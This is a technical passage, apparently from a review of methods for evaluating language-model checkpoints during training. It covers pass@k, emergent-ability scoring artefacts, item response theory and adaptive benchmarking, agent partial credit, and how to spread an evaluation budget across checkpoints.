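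Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, tracked the gap between pass@16 and pass@1 during the initial training of a 2.5-billion-parameter model to gauge how much each checkpoint would gain from post-training. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. Late in the run, pass@1 kept improving while pass@16 levelled off or declined, and around the same time the benefit of post-training shrank. They combined the gap with scores on 20 benchmarks to predict how well a checkpoint would call software tools after post-training. They fitted the predictor to checkpoints from the first 500,000 steps and tested it on later ones. The evidence comes from a single run, and the gap was only one of several inputs to the predictor.

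Reinforcement learning often samples too few answers per problem to detect rare successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes training with eight answers per problem, where the lowest observable pass rate above zero is 1/8. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% would show no successes 92% of the time, even though 256 attempts would have a 92% chance of solving it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a statistical model to a small number of answers to predict the success rate for many more, and checks the predictions using 10,000 answers per problem.

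### Are sudden jumps an artefact of scoring?

Tasks with many steps can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each is independent of the others:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance of no successes on 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 32% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1% |
| 90% | 34.9% | less than 0.01% |
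| 95% | 59.9% | less than 0.01% |

A team that sees only whole-task results would probably notice little while the rate per step rose from 50% to 70%, and then see a steep climb. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly in larger models, can be explained this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that discontinuous or nonlinear scores produce apparent jumps, while continuous or linear ones produce smooth, predictable changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the discontinuous case formally, treating the score on a right-or-wrong test as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. This probability can rise steeply while the hidden score changes gradually.

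Some jumps persist under continuous scores, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. Two continuous scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), began to improve at the same point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, successful and unsuccessful models formed separate clusters, even when scored by a continuous measure based on the model's least likely correct token.

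*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from within single training runs. It studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. The timing varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the later patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the missing performance.

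This suggests that a continuous score won't always give early warning. But the experiment tracked the raw probability, where a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is hard to see. Bits-per-byte uses a logarithm, which would make such a rise visible. Each task also consisted of a single prompt. A test that averages many skills learned at different times could have a smooth curve even if every skill appeared abruptly.

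Hu and colleagues found that on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, the pass rate rose smoothly with model size, but faster than their usual formula predicted. They proved that if each step followed the formula, combining several steps would slow this growth, so the number of steps can't explain these cases. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. A team that sees a jump in a right-or-wrong score should therefore check a continuous score before deciding that the model changed suddenly.

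### Does a smoother score track the capability?

The main objection to bits-per-byte is that a model can improve on it without solving more problems. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in 100,000 improves the score as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, although only the second change would matter to someone using the model.

A further difficulty with multiple-choice tests is that accuracy depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong choices, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. If a model gives the correct choice 40% and each of three wrong choices 20%, it gets the question right, but if it gives one wrong choice the remaining 60%, it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation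 from the probability of the correct choice to accuracy for five model families on 12 benchmarks.

For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. Rescaling the probabilities so that the offered choices added up to 100% reduced that share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the wrong choices. As models received more training compute, they typically gave more probability to both the correct choice and the wrong ones. Part of the smooth improvement in bits-per-byte may therefore come from learning what an answer looks like rather than which answer is right.

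Bits-per-byte also depends on one reference answer. Many programming problems have several correct solutions, and a checkpoint that learns a different one may score worse while solving more problems. For models that reason at length before answering, the probability of an answer straight after the question is a weak guide to the answer they would give after reasoning. Hu and colleagues prefer sampling because a loss value can't be converted into a pass rate without also measuring pass rates. They do use the loss on the correct answer to improve their predictions for questions with too few successes.

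Heineman and colleagues found that bits-per-byte often makes larger models' scores easier to predict. It reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models on 73% of benchmarks. On MBPP, the error fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. But it rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on the reading test SQuAD, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on the quiz test Jeopardy. A team can't assume that the smoother score predicts better without checking on each test.

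The objection is strongest for agents, which have no single correct text to score. Scores on simpler tests can also be poor substitutes for agent results. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. With MMLU scores this close, the six models can't show much correlation between MMLU and any other test, but their spread on SWE-bench Verified shows how much MMLU leaves out. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem within one run, where the average score on their 20 benchmarks could keep rising after post-training results had stalled.

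Qin and colleagues turned successful attempts at agent tasks into short questions for checkpoints that can't yet work as agents. A model reads the task and the steps so far, then picks the best next plan from several options or writes the next command. Across models from several developers, scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores than MMLU scores did. That correlation doesn't establish that the question scores track changes between checkpoints of one run. Because the earlier steps come from a successful attempt, the questions also don't test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

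### Partial credit for agent tasks

Agents that can attempt whole tasks still fail many of them, and a team can learn more from those failures by grading the steps. Phuong and colleagues proposed a milestone method for this in 2024. They divide a task into stages, start the agent at each stage as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stages 1 to n − 1)

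*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling.

Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has a 30% chance of passing each one, so it completes the whole task 0.8% of the time. In 100 full attempts, there is a 44% chance that it fails every time. If the team instead runs 25 attempts at each stage, it can expect seven or eight successes per stage, and the standard error of the estimated whole-task rate falls from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.5.

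Scoring each stage separately also makes changes easier to detect. If a later checkpoint has a 40% chance of success at each stage, its whole-task success rate rises to 2.6%. Detecting that rise takes roughly 850 full attempts per checkpoint, while detecting the 10-point rise in the average stage success rate takes about 350 attempts, each at only one stage.

But the method assumes that an agent must complete every stage in order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on ten tasks, with 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each stage. When a full attempt counted as successful only if the agent had completed every stage in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer was graded, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently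 underestimated the agent's success rate. Agents sometimes reached the answer by another route, even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order.

They also examined a method in which an expert picks a promising action from several the agent proposes at each step, and the evaluators lower the estimated success rate to account for the help. This method underestimated the agent even more. The correction at least halves the estimate at every step, even where almost any action would have worked.

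Failures at every stage are also harder to interpret than failures on a single-step task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails ten times at each of four stages. They calculate how many further attempts it could make before the evidence no longer rules out, at 97.5% confidence, a 1% or greater chance of completing the task. The limit is 185 attempts at individual stages if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at a stage in real use than it was when the evaluators placed it there.

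An underestimate matters less for tracking a training run if it stays the same across checkpoints. But it may change, because a checkpoint that learns a shortcut could do worse on the prescribed stages while completing the task more often. A team that relies on stage scores therefore still needs to grade some full attempts by outcome alone.

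## Can a short, well-chosen test replace a long one?

Many questions in a large benchmark provide almost no information about a particular checkpoint, because the checkpoint is nearly certain to get them right or nearly certain to get them wrong. If developers knew which questions these were, they could leave them out. Designers of school exams have worked on this problem for decades, mainly using item response theory, which several groups have now tried on language models.

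### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Item response theory describes each test-taker by an ability, θ, and each question by two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises around b. In the two-parameter model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Abilities and difficulties share one scale, usually set so that the test-takers' abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

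A small rise in ability changes the chance of a correct answer by aP(1 − P) per unit, while the variance of a single answer is P(1 − P). Squaring the change and dividing it by the variance gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down the ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. For questions with a discrimination of 1:

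| Chance of a correct answer | Chance after ability rises by 0.5 | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.010 | 2,530 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 0.048 | 530 |
| 20% | 29% | 0.16 | 160 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 87% | 0.16 | 160 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 0.048 | 530 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.010 | 2,530 |

To detect the same gain in ability, a test made of questions that the checkpoint solves 99% of the time would need 25 times as many questions as one made of questions it solves half the time. A gain in ability barely raises a pass rate that is already near 100%, and this outweighs the fact that a one-point change in pass rate is easier to detect there.

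When a question's difficulty matches the checkpoint's ability, its information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so 25 such questions with a discrimination of 2 provide as much information as 100 with a discrimination of 1. But questions with high discrimination are informative over a narrower range of ability. If the checkpoint's ability is 3 units above the difficulty, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides less than a quarter of the information that one with a discrimination of 1 does.

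Guessing also lowers the information a question provides. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a three-parameter model in which the chance of a correct answer can't fall below a guessing rate. With four options and a guessing rate of 25%, a question whose difficulty equals the checkpoint's ability provides 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25. But across 172 language models and 22 datasets, Truong and colleagues found that neither the two-parameter nor the three-parameter model predicted answers better than the Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination. They suspect that 172 language models were too few to estimate the extra parameters well.

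### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item response theory to test checkpoints. They first took the results of 102 finished models on six benchmarks and estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then tests each checkpoint as follows:

1. Start from a default estimate of the checkpoint's ability.
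2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused question at the current estimate, and ask the question with the most.
3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, keeping the difficulties and discriminations fixed.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then report the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct.

The estimate combines the answers with a prior assumption about plausible abilities, which keeps it finite even if every answer so far is correct. Suppose the prior is a standard bell curve, all questions have a discrimination of 1, and the first question has a difficulty of 0. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.40, so the next question has a difficulty close to 0.40. Another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.74, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.07. Stronger checkpoints therefore get harder questions.

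Each benchmark has its own ability scale. When Hofmann and colleagues tried a single scale for all six, it hid a real decline in one model, Amber. Amber's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell during training, but its estimated ability rose because the shared scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend.

They tried the method on the pretraining runs of six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each. To measure how jagged a training curve was, they added up the sizes of all the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the overall change from first to last. A curve that only rises scores about 1. They also measured how well a result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 100 questions per benchmark, the averages were:

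| Method | Step-to-step variation | Error in predicted rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 19.8 | 16.9 places |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 17.8 | 10.6 places |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 6.1 | 8.7 places |
| tinyBenchmarks (fixed questions) | 30.5 | 9.8 places |

Most of the improvement in predicted rank came from scoring by ability, and most of the improvement in smoothness came from choosing questions to suit the checkpoint.

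MMLU has a large influence on the averages for step-to-step variation. Random selection scored 49.7 there and Fluid Benchmarking 6.3, probably because some of the models barely improve on MMLU, so the denominator, their overall change, is close to zero. Without MMLU, the average is 13.8 for random selection and 6.0 for Fluid Benchmarking, which is still a large improvement. Small denominators would also explain why accuracy varied more on the full benchmarks (23.8) than on 500 random questions (10.2), even though using more questions shouldn't make a curve noisier.

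A smooth curve doesn't show that a method has power, since a method that missed real dips would also produce one. Better evidence comes from the last 30% of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 run, where accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level while estimated ability kept rising to the end. Fluid Benchmarking also avoids many questions with a wrong answer marked as correct, because they usually don't separate strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of these mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in a Fluid Benchmarking set.

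Developers can stop testing a checkpoint once the ability estimate is precise enough, rather than fixing the number of questions in advance. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the estimate's standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For an OLMo model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed number would have been too many for some checkpoints and too few for others.

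This precision is enough to place a checkpoint roughly on the leaderboard, but not to compare it with a close neighbour. If two checkpoints differ by one of those gaps and each estimate has a standard error of the same size, a test at the usual 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference only about 11% of the time. For 80% power, each standard error has to be about a quarter of the gap, which requires about 16 times as much information. That means at least 1,250 questions instead of 80, and more in practice, because the method asks the most informative questions first and later ones add less.

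### Fixed short tests

A fixed short test is simpler because every checkpoint answers the same questions. The best-known example is tinyBenchmarks (2024), which uses item response theory to group a benchmark's questions, keeps 100 representatives, and weights each by the size of its group.

When Madaan and colleagues tried tinyBenchmarks on their ten training runs that differed only in random seed, the scores were much noisier than on the full benchmarks. The standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.2 to at least 2.1 points on HellaSwag, from 0.8 to 1.8 on ARC Challenge and from 0.4 to 1.2 on GSM8K. Scores also rose less steadily during training. Across 70 models, the short tests reversed up to 12% of the full benchmarks' pairwise rankings, and reversals were more common among the better models. Madaan and colleagues called this "the false promise of item response theory" for language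 models, although they found the short tests useful for estimating a model's average score.

Some extra noise was inevitable because the comparison was between 100 questions and as many as 10,042. The table above makes a fairer comparison, between tests of equal size, and tinyBenchmarks was still noisier than random selection. Unequal question weights are probably part of the reason. If half of 100 questions count four times as much as the other half, the score is about as precise as one from 74 equally weighted questions.

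Hofmann and colleagues replied that the problem comes from giving every checkpoint the same questions, not from item response theory itself. Their results support this for pretraining, because item response theory gave much smoother curves when questions were selected adaptively for each checkpoint.

Newer methods for building fixed tests focus on predicting the full score. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that are informative about the full score without duplicating each other, then predict the score with a flexible form of regression. On questions marked right or wrong, this combination beat every other method they compared. But a short test can predict average scores well and still be too noisy to compare similar models, as the results from Madaan and colleagues show.

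Wang's more basic objection is that when answer noise is high, a few questions can't provide a reliable signal, and developers can't reliably tell which questions cause the noise. The size of the calibration data suggests he has a point. With one answer from each of 102 models, the standard error of a question's estimated difficulty is at least 0.2 if its discrimination is 1, even in the ideal case where every model's ability matches the difficulty. Discrimination is even harder to estimate. A method that picks the questions with the highest estimated discrimination will also pick some whose estimates are high only by luck, just as an underpowered test exaggerates the effects it finds.

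Hofmann and colleagues' results don't settle this, because five of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice. Developers usually score such tests from the model's probabilities, which avoids the noise of sampling answers. Wang's objection is stronger for agents and other models that write out sampled answers.

### Choosing subtasks instead of questions

Selecting whole groups of questions avoids part of this problem, since a group's average is less noisy than a single answer. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, which compares the spread between models with the fluctuation between checkpoints. They then added subjects one at a time, starting with the highest ratio. The top 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than all 57. Using only those 16 also made small models' rankings of training texts agree with larger models' rankings 2.6 percentage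 points more often. The 25 training texts form 300 pairs, so small and larger models put about eight more pairs in the same order. On AutoBencher, a set of automatically generated questions, six subtasks had a higher ratio than the full set, and agreement rose by 5 percentage points.

The gains are modest, and some could come from picking subjects that happened to suit these particular models. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, because about seven subjects would be on both lists by chance, and ten or more would be about 8% of the time.

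The signal-to-noise ratio also leaves out question noise, since every model answers the same questions. A subset can therefore have a better ratio than the full benchmark and still give a less precise estimate of the true score. A team choosing between training recipes may accept the lower precision, but dropping 41 of the 57 subjects is a poor choice for measuring how much a checkpoint has learned across all of them.

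### A working agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* provides a test with real agent runs. In this study, She and Lin (2026) used 574 past runs of an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Each run covered up to 519 questions and took about three hours. They fitted their methods to the first 287 runs and checked how well a partial test would have predicted the full score in the later 287. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

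| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Fixed set, spread evenly over difficulty | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive, Rasch model | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | under 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Adaptive testing with the Rasch model did worse than random selection at 50 questions, which fits Wang's concern. The Rasch model treats all questions as equally discriminating, so the adaptive test picks those with a predicted pass rate near 50%. In repeated runs of one agent, some of these are probably questions that every version solves about half the time, so they are of little use for finding the better version. The more detailed model, which gives each question its own discrimination on several abilities, beat random selection at every test size.

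She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that recent runs had nearly always passed or nearly always failed. With the agent still answering 69% of the questions, this method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a random selection of about the same size. Reused results can't change when the agent does, which is a serious drawback in a test meant to detect change.

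Despite the adaptive method's lower error, She and Lin put the fixed sets into use. They ranked the questions by difficulty, divided the ranking into equal slices, one for each question they wanted, and took the middle question from each. Developers know in advance how long such a test will take, can run all the questions at once and can compare two checkpoints question by question. With adaptive testing, they have to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, so 50 one-hour tasks take more than two days unless they choose questions in batches. Two checkpoints may also get different questions, in which case developers can't compare them question by question and have to rely on the estimated difficulties.

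The fixed sets also worked on five other agents without any new fitting. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for random selection. Choosing the questions using a single day of past runs (14 runs) worked about as well as using four weeks. She and Lin think this may be because the agent changed little from day to day, which is less likely for a model in training.

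They measured errors in the predicted score, not how often a partial test would miss a decline or raise a false alarm. An average error of 1.0 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 if the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors in two runs are also independent, the partial tests could detect a difference between full scores with 80% power only if it is at least about 5 points. The full scores also contain answer noise, so the smallest detectable change in the agent is even larger.

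### Safety tests

An adaptive safety test works the same way, except that ability means a tendency to respond safely. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They fitted the questions' parameters on some models, then used a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, to measure how closely a short test's ranking of ten other models matched the full benchmark's.

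On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, the adaptive method reached an average correlation of 0.91 with six of the 5,694 questions, compared with 0.73 for six random questions. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to bioweapons, it needed 78 of the 1,273 questions to reach 0.90, but 78 random questions reached 0.86. Random selection did about as well as the adaptive method on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random questions reached 0.90 and the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

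Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to help most where discrimination varies widely between questions, because a test then has a few very informative questions to select. This was a useful rule of thumb, but SafetyBench was an exception, with the second-widest variation of the six benchmarks. SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio had results from only 29 models, so their estimated parameters were probably less reliable.

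A high rank correlation with the long test is only weak evidence that a short test can compare checkpoints. If the short test swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through ten models, it would get five neighbouring pairs wrong and still have a correlation of 0.94. Six questions may be enough to separate a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but they won't show whether this week's checkpoint is slightly less safe than last week's.

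Adaptive test results are also hard to compare with action levels, because developers usually set those levels as pass rates and an adaptive test produces an ability estimate. To convert the estimate to a pass rate, a team can use the fitted model to predict the chance of success on each skipped question, then average these chances with the real results. The accuracy of this pass rate depends on the difficulty estimates for the skipped questions, and near an action level the hardest questions often matter most.

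### Questions that no earlier model has solved

The best-known limit of these methods affects the most capable models. If none of the 102 models used for fitting solved a question, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, and only the prior assumption keeps the estimate finite. All such questions have the same record of failures, so they all get the same maximum difficulty, even though one might be just beyond the best of the 102 models, another might need a far stronger model, and a third might have a wrong answer key. A checkpoint stronger than all the earlier models will soon reach these questions, and the method cannot choose between them.

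The resulting errors can be large. Suppose the method gives every unsolved question a difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 1, but half of them really have a difficulty of 7. A checkpoint with an ability of 5 would solve 73% of the easier half and 12% of the harder half. Its estimated ability would be about 5, which is correct, if its test used only questions from the easier half, but about 2 if the test used only questions from the harder half. If the test used different unsolved questions from one checkpoint to the next, the change in questions could look like a large gain or loss in ability.

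Discarding these questions because they have never separated any models would be worse. Madaan and colleagues split 70 models into the best 14 and the rest, and found that how well a question separated the weaker models was often a poor guide to how well it separated the stronger ones. Some questions that every weaker model failed were informative about the stronger ones. When the researchers split the models at random instead, the estimates from the two groups agreed much better. A training run resembles the split by strength, because developers fit the question parameters on earlier, weaker models and then test stronger ones.

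Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly as new models appear. A laboratory training the strongest model of its time may have few comparable models to fit on, though it can add its own recent checkpoints. As a partial alternative, Truong and colleagues predict a question's difficulty from its text. Their method can give different difficulties to two questions that no model has solved, but it is trained on questions with known results, so its predictions for harder ones are extrapolations.

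Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. They note that random selection can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from earlier ones, and advise testing directly on tasks for which a method has no reliable data. For a frontier run, a team could select adaptively among the questions that earlier models sometimes solved and give every checkpoint the same set of unsolved questions. Many dangerous-capability tests consist largely of tasks that earlier models failed or never tried, so there is little a team can safely leave out.

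## Is it better to test many checkpoints roughly or a few precisely?

A team that can't safely shorten its test can run the full test on fewer checkpoints, or test every checkpoint with a few questions and combine the results. The better choice depends mostly on how the ability is changing and how much time and compute it takes to test one more checkpoint.

The total cost of testing a training run is:

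total cost = C × (F + m × a)

C is the number of checkpoints tested, m is the number of answers drawn from each, and a is the cost of one answer. F is the fixed cost per checkpoint, including loading the model, starting the test environment and any staff time spent adapting prompts or checking results. If F were zero, testing 30 checkpoints with 100 answers each would cost the same as testing six with 500 each.

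### A steady level or a steady trend

Suppose the true score is not changing, apart from training noise, and each checkpoint gets new questions. The team averages the scores of all the checkpoints it tests. The variance of that average is:

variance of the pooled score = (v/m + τ²) / C

Here v is the variance of a single answer's score, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, and τ² is the variance of the training noise. With 3,000 answers in total, the standard errors are:

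| Design | No training noise | Training noise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint × 3,000 answers | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 6 checkpoints × 500 answers | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 30 checkpoints × 100 answers | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

Without training noise, only the total number of answers matters. But training noise may make a checkpoint's score temporarily one point too high, and a team that tests only that checkpoint can't correct the error by collecting more answers. Spreading the same number of answers over several checkpoints averages this noise out. Training noise of 1 point is realistic for some tests, such as HumanEval.

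The result is similar when the score rises in a straight line. If the team spaces its tests evenly from the start of the period to the end, the estimated total rise has a standard error of 2.9 points with six checkpoints and 3.1 points with 30 (again with 1 point of training noise). A team that was certain the line was straight could estimate the rise more precisely by testing only near the two ends, but it would then be unable to detect a curve.

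### The best number of answers per checkpoint

Fixed costs favour fewer, larger tests, and training noise favours more, smaller ones. For a given total cost, the variance of the pooled score is proportional to (v/m + τ²)(F + ma), which multiplies out to:

va + τ²F + vF/m + τ²ma

As with the best number of repeats per question, the minimum is where the last two terms are equal:

best m = √((v/τ²) × (F/a))

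At a pass rate near 50%, this gives:

| Fixed cost of a checkpoint, in answers | Training noise 0.5 points | Training noise 1 point | Training noise 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 320 | 160 | 80 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 790 |

Consider a team with a training noise of 1 point, a fixed cost equal to 100 answers, and enough money for 12,000 answers if there were no fixed costs. The best test has 500 answers, so each checkpoint costs as much as 600, and the team can afford 20 of them. Other ways of spending the same money compare as follows:

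| Checkpoints | Answers per checkpoint | Standard error of the pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,900 | 1.10 points |
| 2 | 5,900 | 0.84 points |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.57 points |
| 20 | 500 | 0.55 points |
| 40 | 200 | 0.58 points |
| 60 | 100 | 0.66 points |

Testing anywhere from 10 to 40 checkpoints is nearly as good as the best design, so a rough guess at the training noise is enough for planning. Concentrating all the testing on one or two checkpoints is much worse.

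The case for small tests is stronger when agent tasks are long. If one attempt costs as much as setting up the checkpoint, the best design has only about 50 attempts per checkpoint. When each attempt costs hundreds of dollars, a team may therefore get better value by spreading attempts over the training run than by saving them all for the final model, provided that it wants to know the general level of performance late in training and not the score of one particular checkpoint.

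The formula assumes that the true score is steady, that training noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next, that each checkpoint is tested on new questions, and that the run has enough checkpoints to choose from. If training noise were zero, the best allocation under the formula would be to collect all the answers from one checkpoint. This is correct for measuring a constant score, but it can't show whether the score has changed.

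### Finding a jump with 3,000 answers

Suppose a run lasts 30,000 steps and the true score jumps just after step 15,000. The team can collect 3,000 answers in total, and the fixed overhead of testing each checkpoint is negligible. It can test six checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps, with 500 answers each, or 30 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, with 100 answers each. Assume that every answer is to a new question and, for now, that there is no training noise.

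These are the chances of detecting the jump in a single comparison, using the power formula for two checkpoints and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Comparison | 6 × 500 | 30 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 20% to 40%, checkpoints on either side of the jump | over 99.9% | 89% |
| Rise from 20% to 40%, next checkpoint against all earlier ones | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Rise from 20% to 25%, checkpoints on either side of the jump | 47% | 13% |
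| Rise from 20% to 25%, next checkpoint against all earlier ones | 62% | 20% |
| Rise from 20% to 25%, all checkpoints before against all after | 91% | 91% |

Both designs detect the rise to 40%, but the team with 30 checkpoints usually sees it at step 16,000, while the team with six has to wait until step 20,000. Afterwards, the team with six knows only that the jump happened within a 5,000-step interval. The team with 30 can assign each checkpoint to whichever of the two levels fits its score better, which puts the jump in the correct 1,000-step interval about 97% of the time.

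If the team with six checkpoints has saved the ones in between, it can date the jump later by testing a saved checkpoint near the middle of the interval, finding which half contains the jump, and repeating the process in that half. Three more tests of 100 answers are enough to narrow 5,000 steps to 1,000, and they use only a tenth of the original budget. Precise dating is therefore a good reason to test densely mainly when someone has to decide during the run whether to continue.

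The rise from 20% to 25% is much harder to detect, and neither design has adequate power to find it between neighbouring checkpoints. If Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons holds, asking every checkpoint the same questions would raise the power to about 76% with 500 questions and 22% with 100. Comparing the newest checkpoint with the average of all earlier ones also helps, and it causes no delay because the earlier results already exist.

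Either design exceeds 80% power on new questions only if the team pools answers across checkpoints on each side of the jump. With 1,500 answers from before the jump, the team needs about 885 from after it for 80% power. The dense design reaches that number at its ninth checkpoint after the jump, 9,000 steps later, and the sparse design at its second, 10,000 steps later. How the team groups answers into checkpoints hardly affects this delay, which depends almost entirely on how many answers it collects per training step.

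Pooling also leaves the date uncertain. Even if the team knew both levels exactly, it would pick the correct 1,000-step interval only about 36% of the time with the dense design, and the correct 5,000-step interval about 80% of the time with the sparse design. In practice, the team also doesn't know in advance where to divide the checkpoints. If it tries every division and keeps the one with the strongest result, it needs a stricter threshold than the one these figures are based on.

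Training noise slightly strengthens the case for testing many checkpoints roughly. If each checkpoint's true score also fluctuates by 1 point, the power of the pooled comparison falls from 91% to 83% with six checkpoints, but only to 89% with 30. The small tests are already so noisy that this fluctuation adds little, and there are more of them to average.

A team that can't afford the delay may be able to pool across tests instead of across time. Wang describes a way to combine several benchmarks at one checkpoint. For each benchmark, the team divides the gain by its standard error to get a z-score, then calculates:

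combined z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

The weights w reflect how much each benchmark matters, and he suggests starting with equal weights. If four benchmarks each show a gain of one standard error, which is far from significant alone, the combined z is 2.0. This assumes the four results are independent, but a temporary fluctuation in the checkpoint could raise all four at once, and adding benchmarks would not average it out. The method also doesn't help when only one test measures an ability, which is common for dangerous capabilities.

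### What averaging has achieved on real runs

Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score for Wang's two training runs from 1.7 to 3.5, a factor of about 2.06. This is close to the factor of 2.12 expected in theory from averaging five independent results when answer noise has 36 times the variance of question noise, as it did between those runs.

But his result benefited from comparing two runs over the same five checkpoints, because whatever both runs learned during that window cancelled out. A team that compares early and late checkpoints of one run has no second run to cancel out what the model learns within each window. Wang also warns that training can produce more noise than signal over a small number of steps, in which case five checkpoints close together may not provide five independent pieces of information.

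Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging scores over several checkpoints leads to better decisions. They used models with 60 million parameters to predict how billion-parameter models trained on different datasets would rank on the average of 30 tasks. When they scored each model by its final checkpoint alone, the small models ordered 68.9% of dataset pairs the same way as the large ones. Averaging the last few checkpoints of every model raised this to 71.3%, or about seven more of the 300 pairs.

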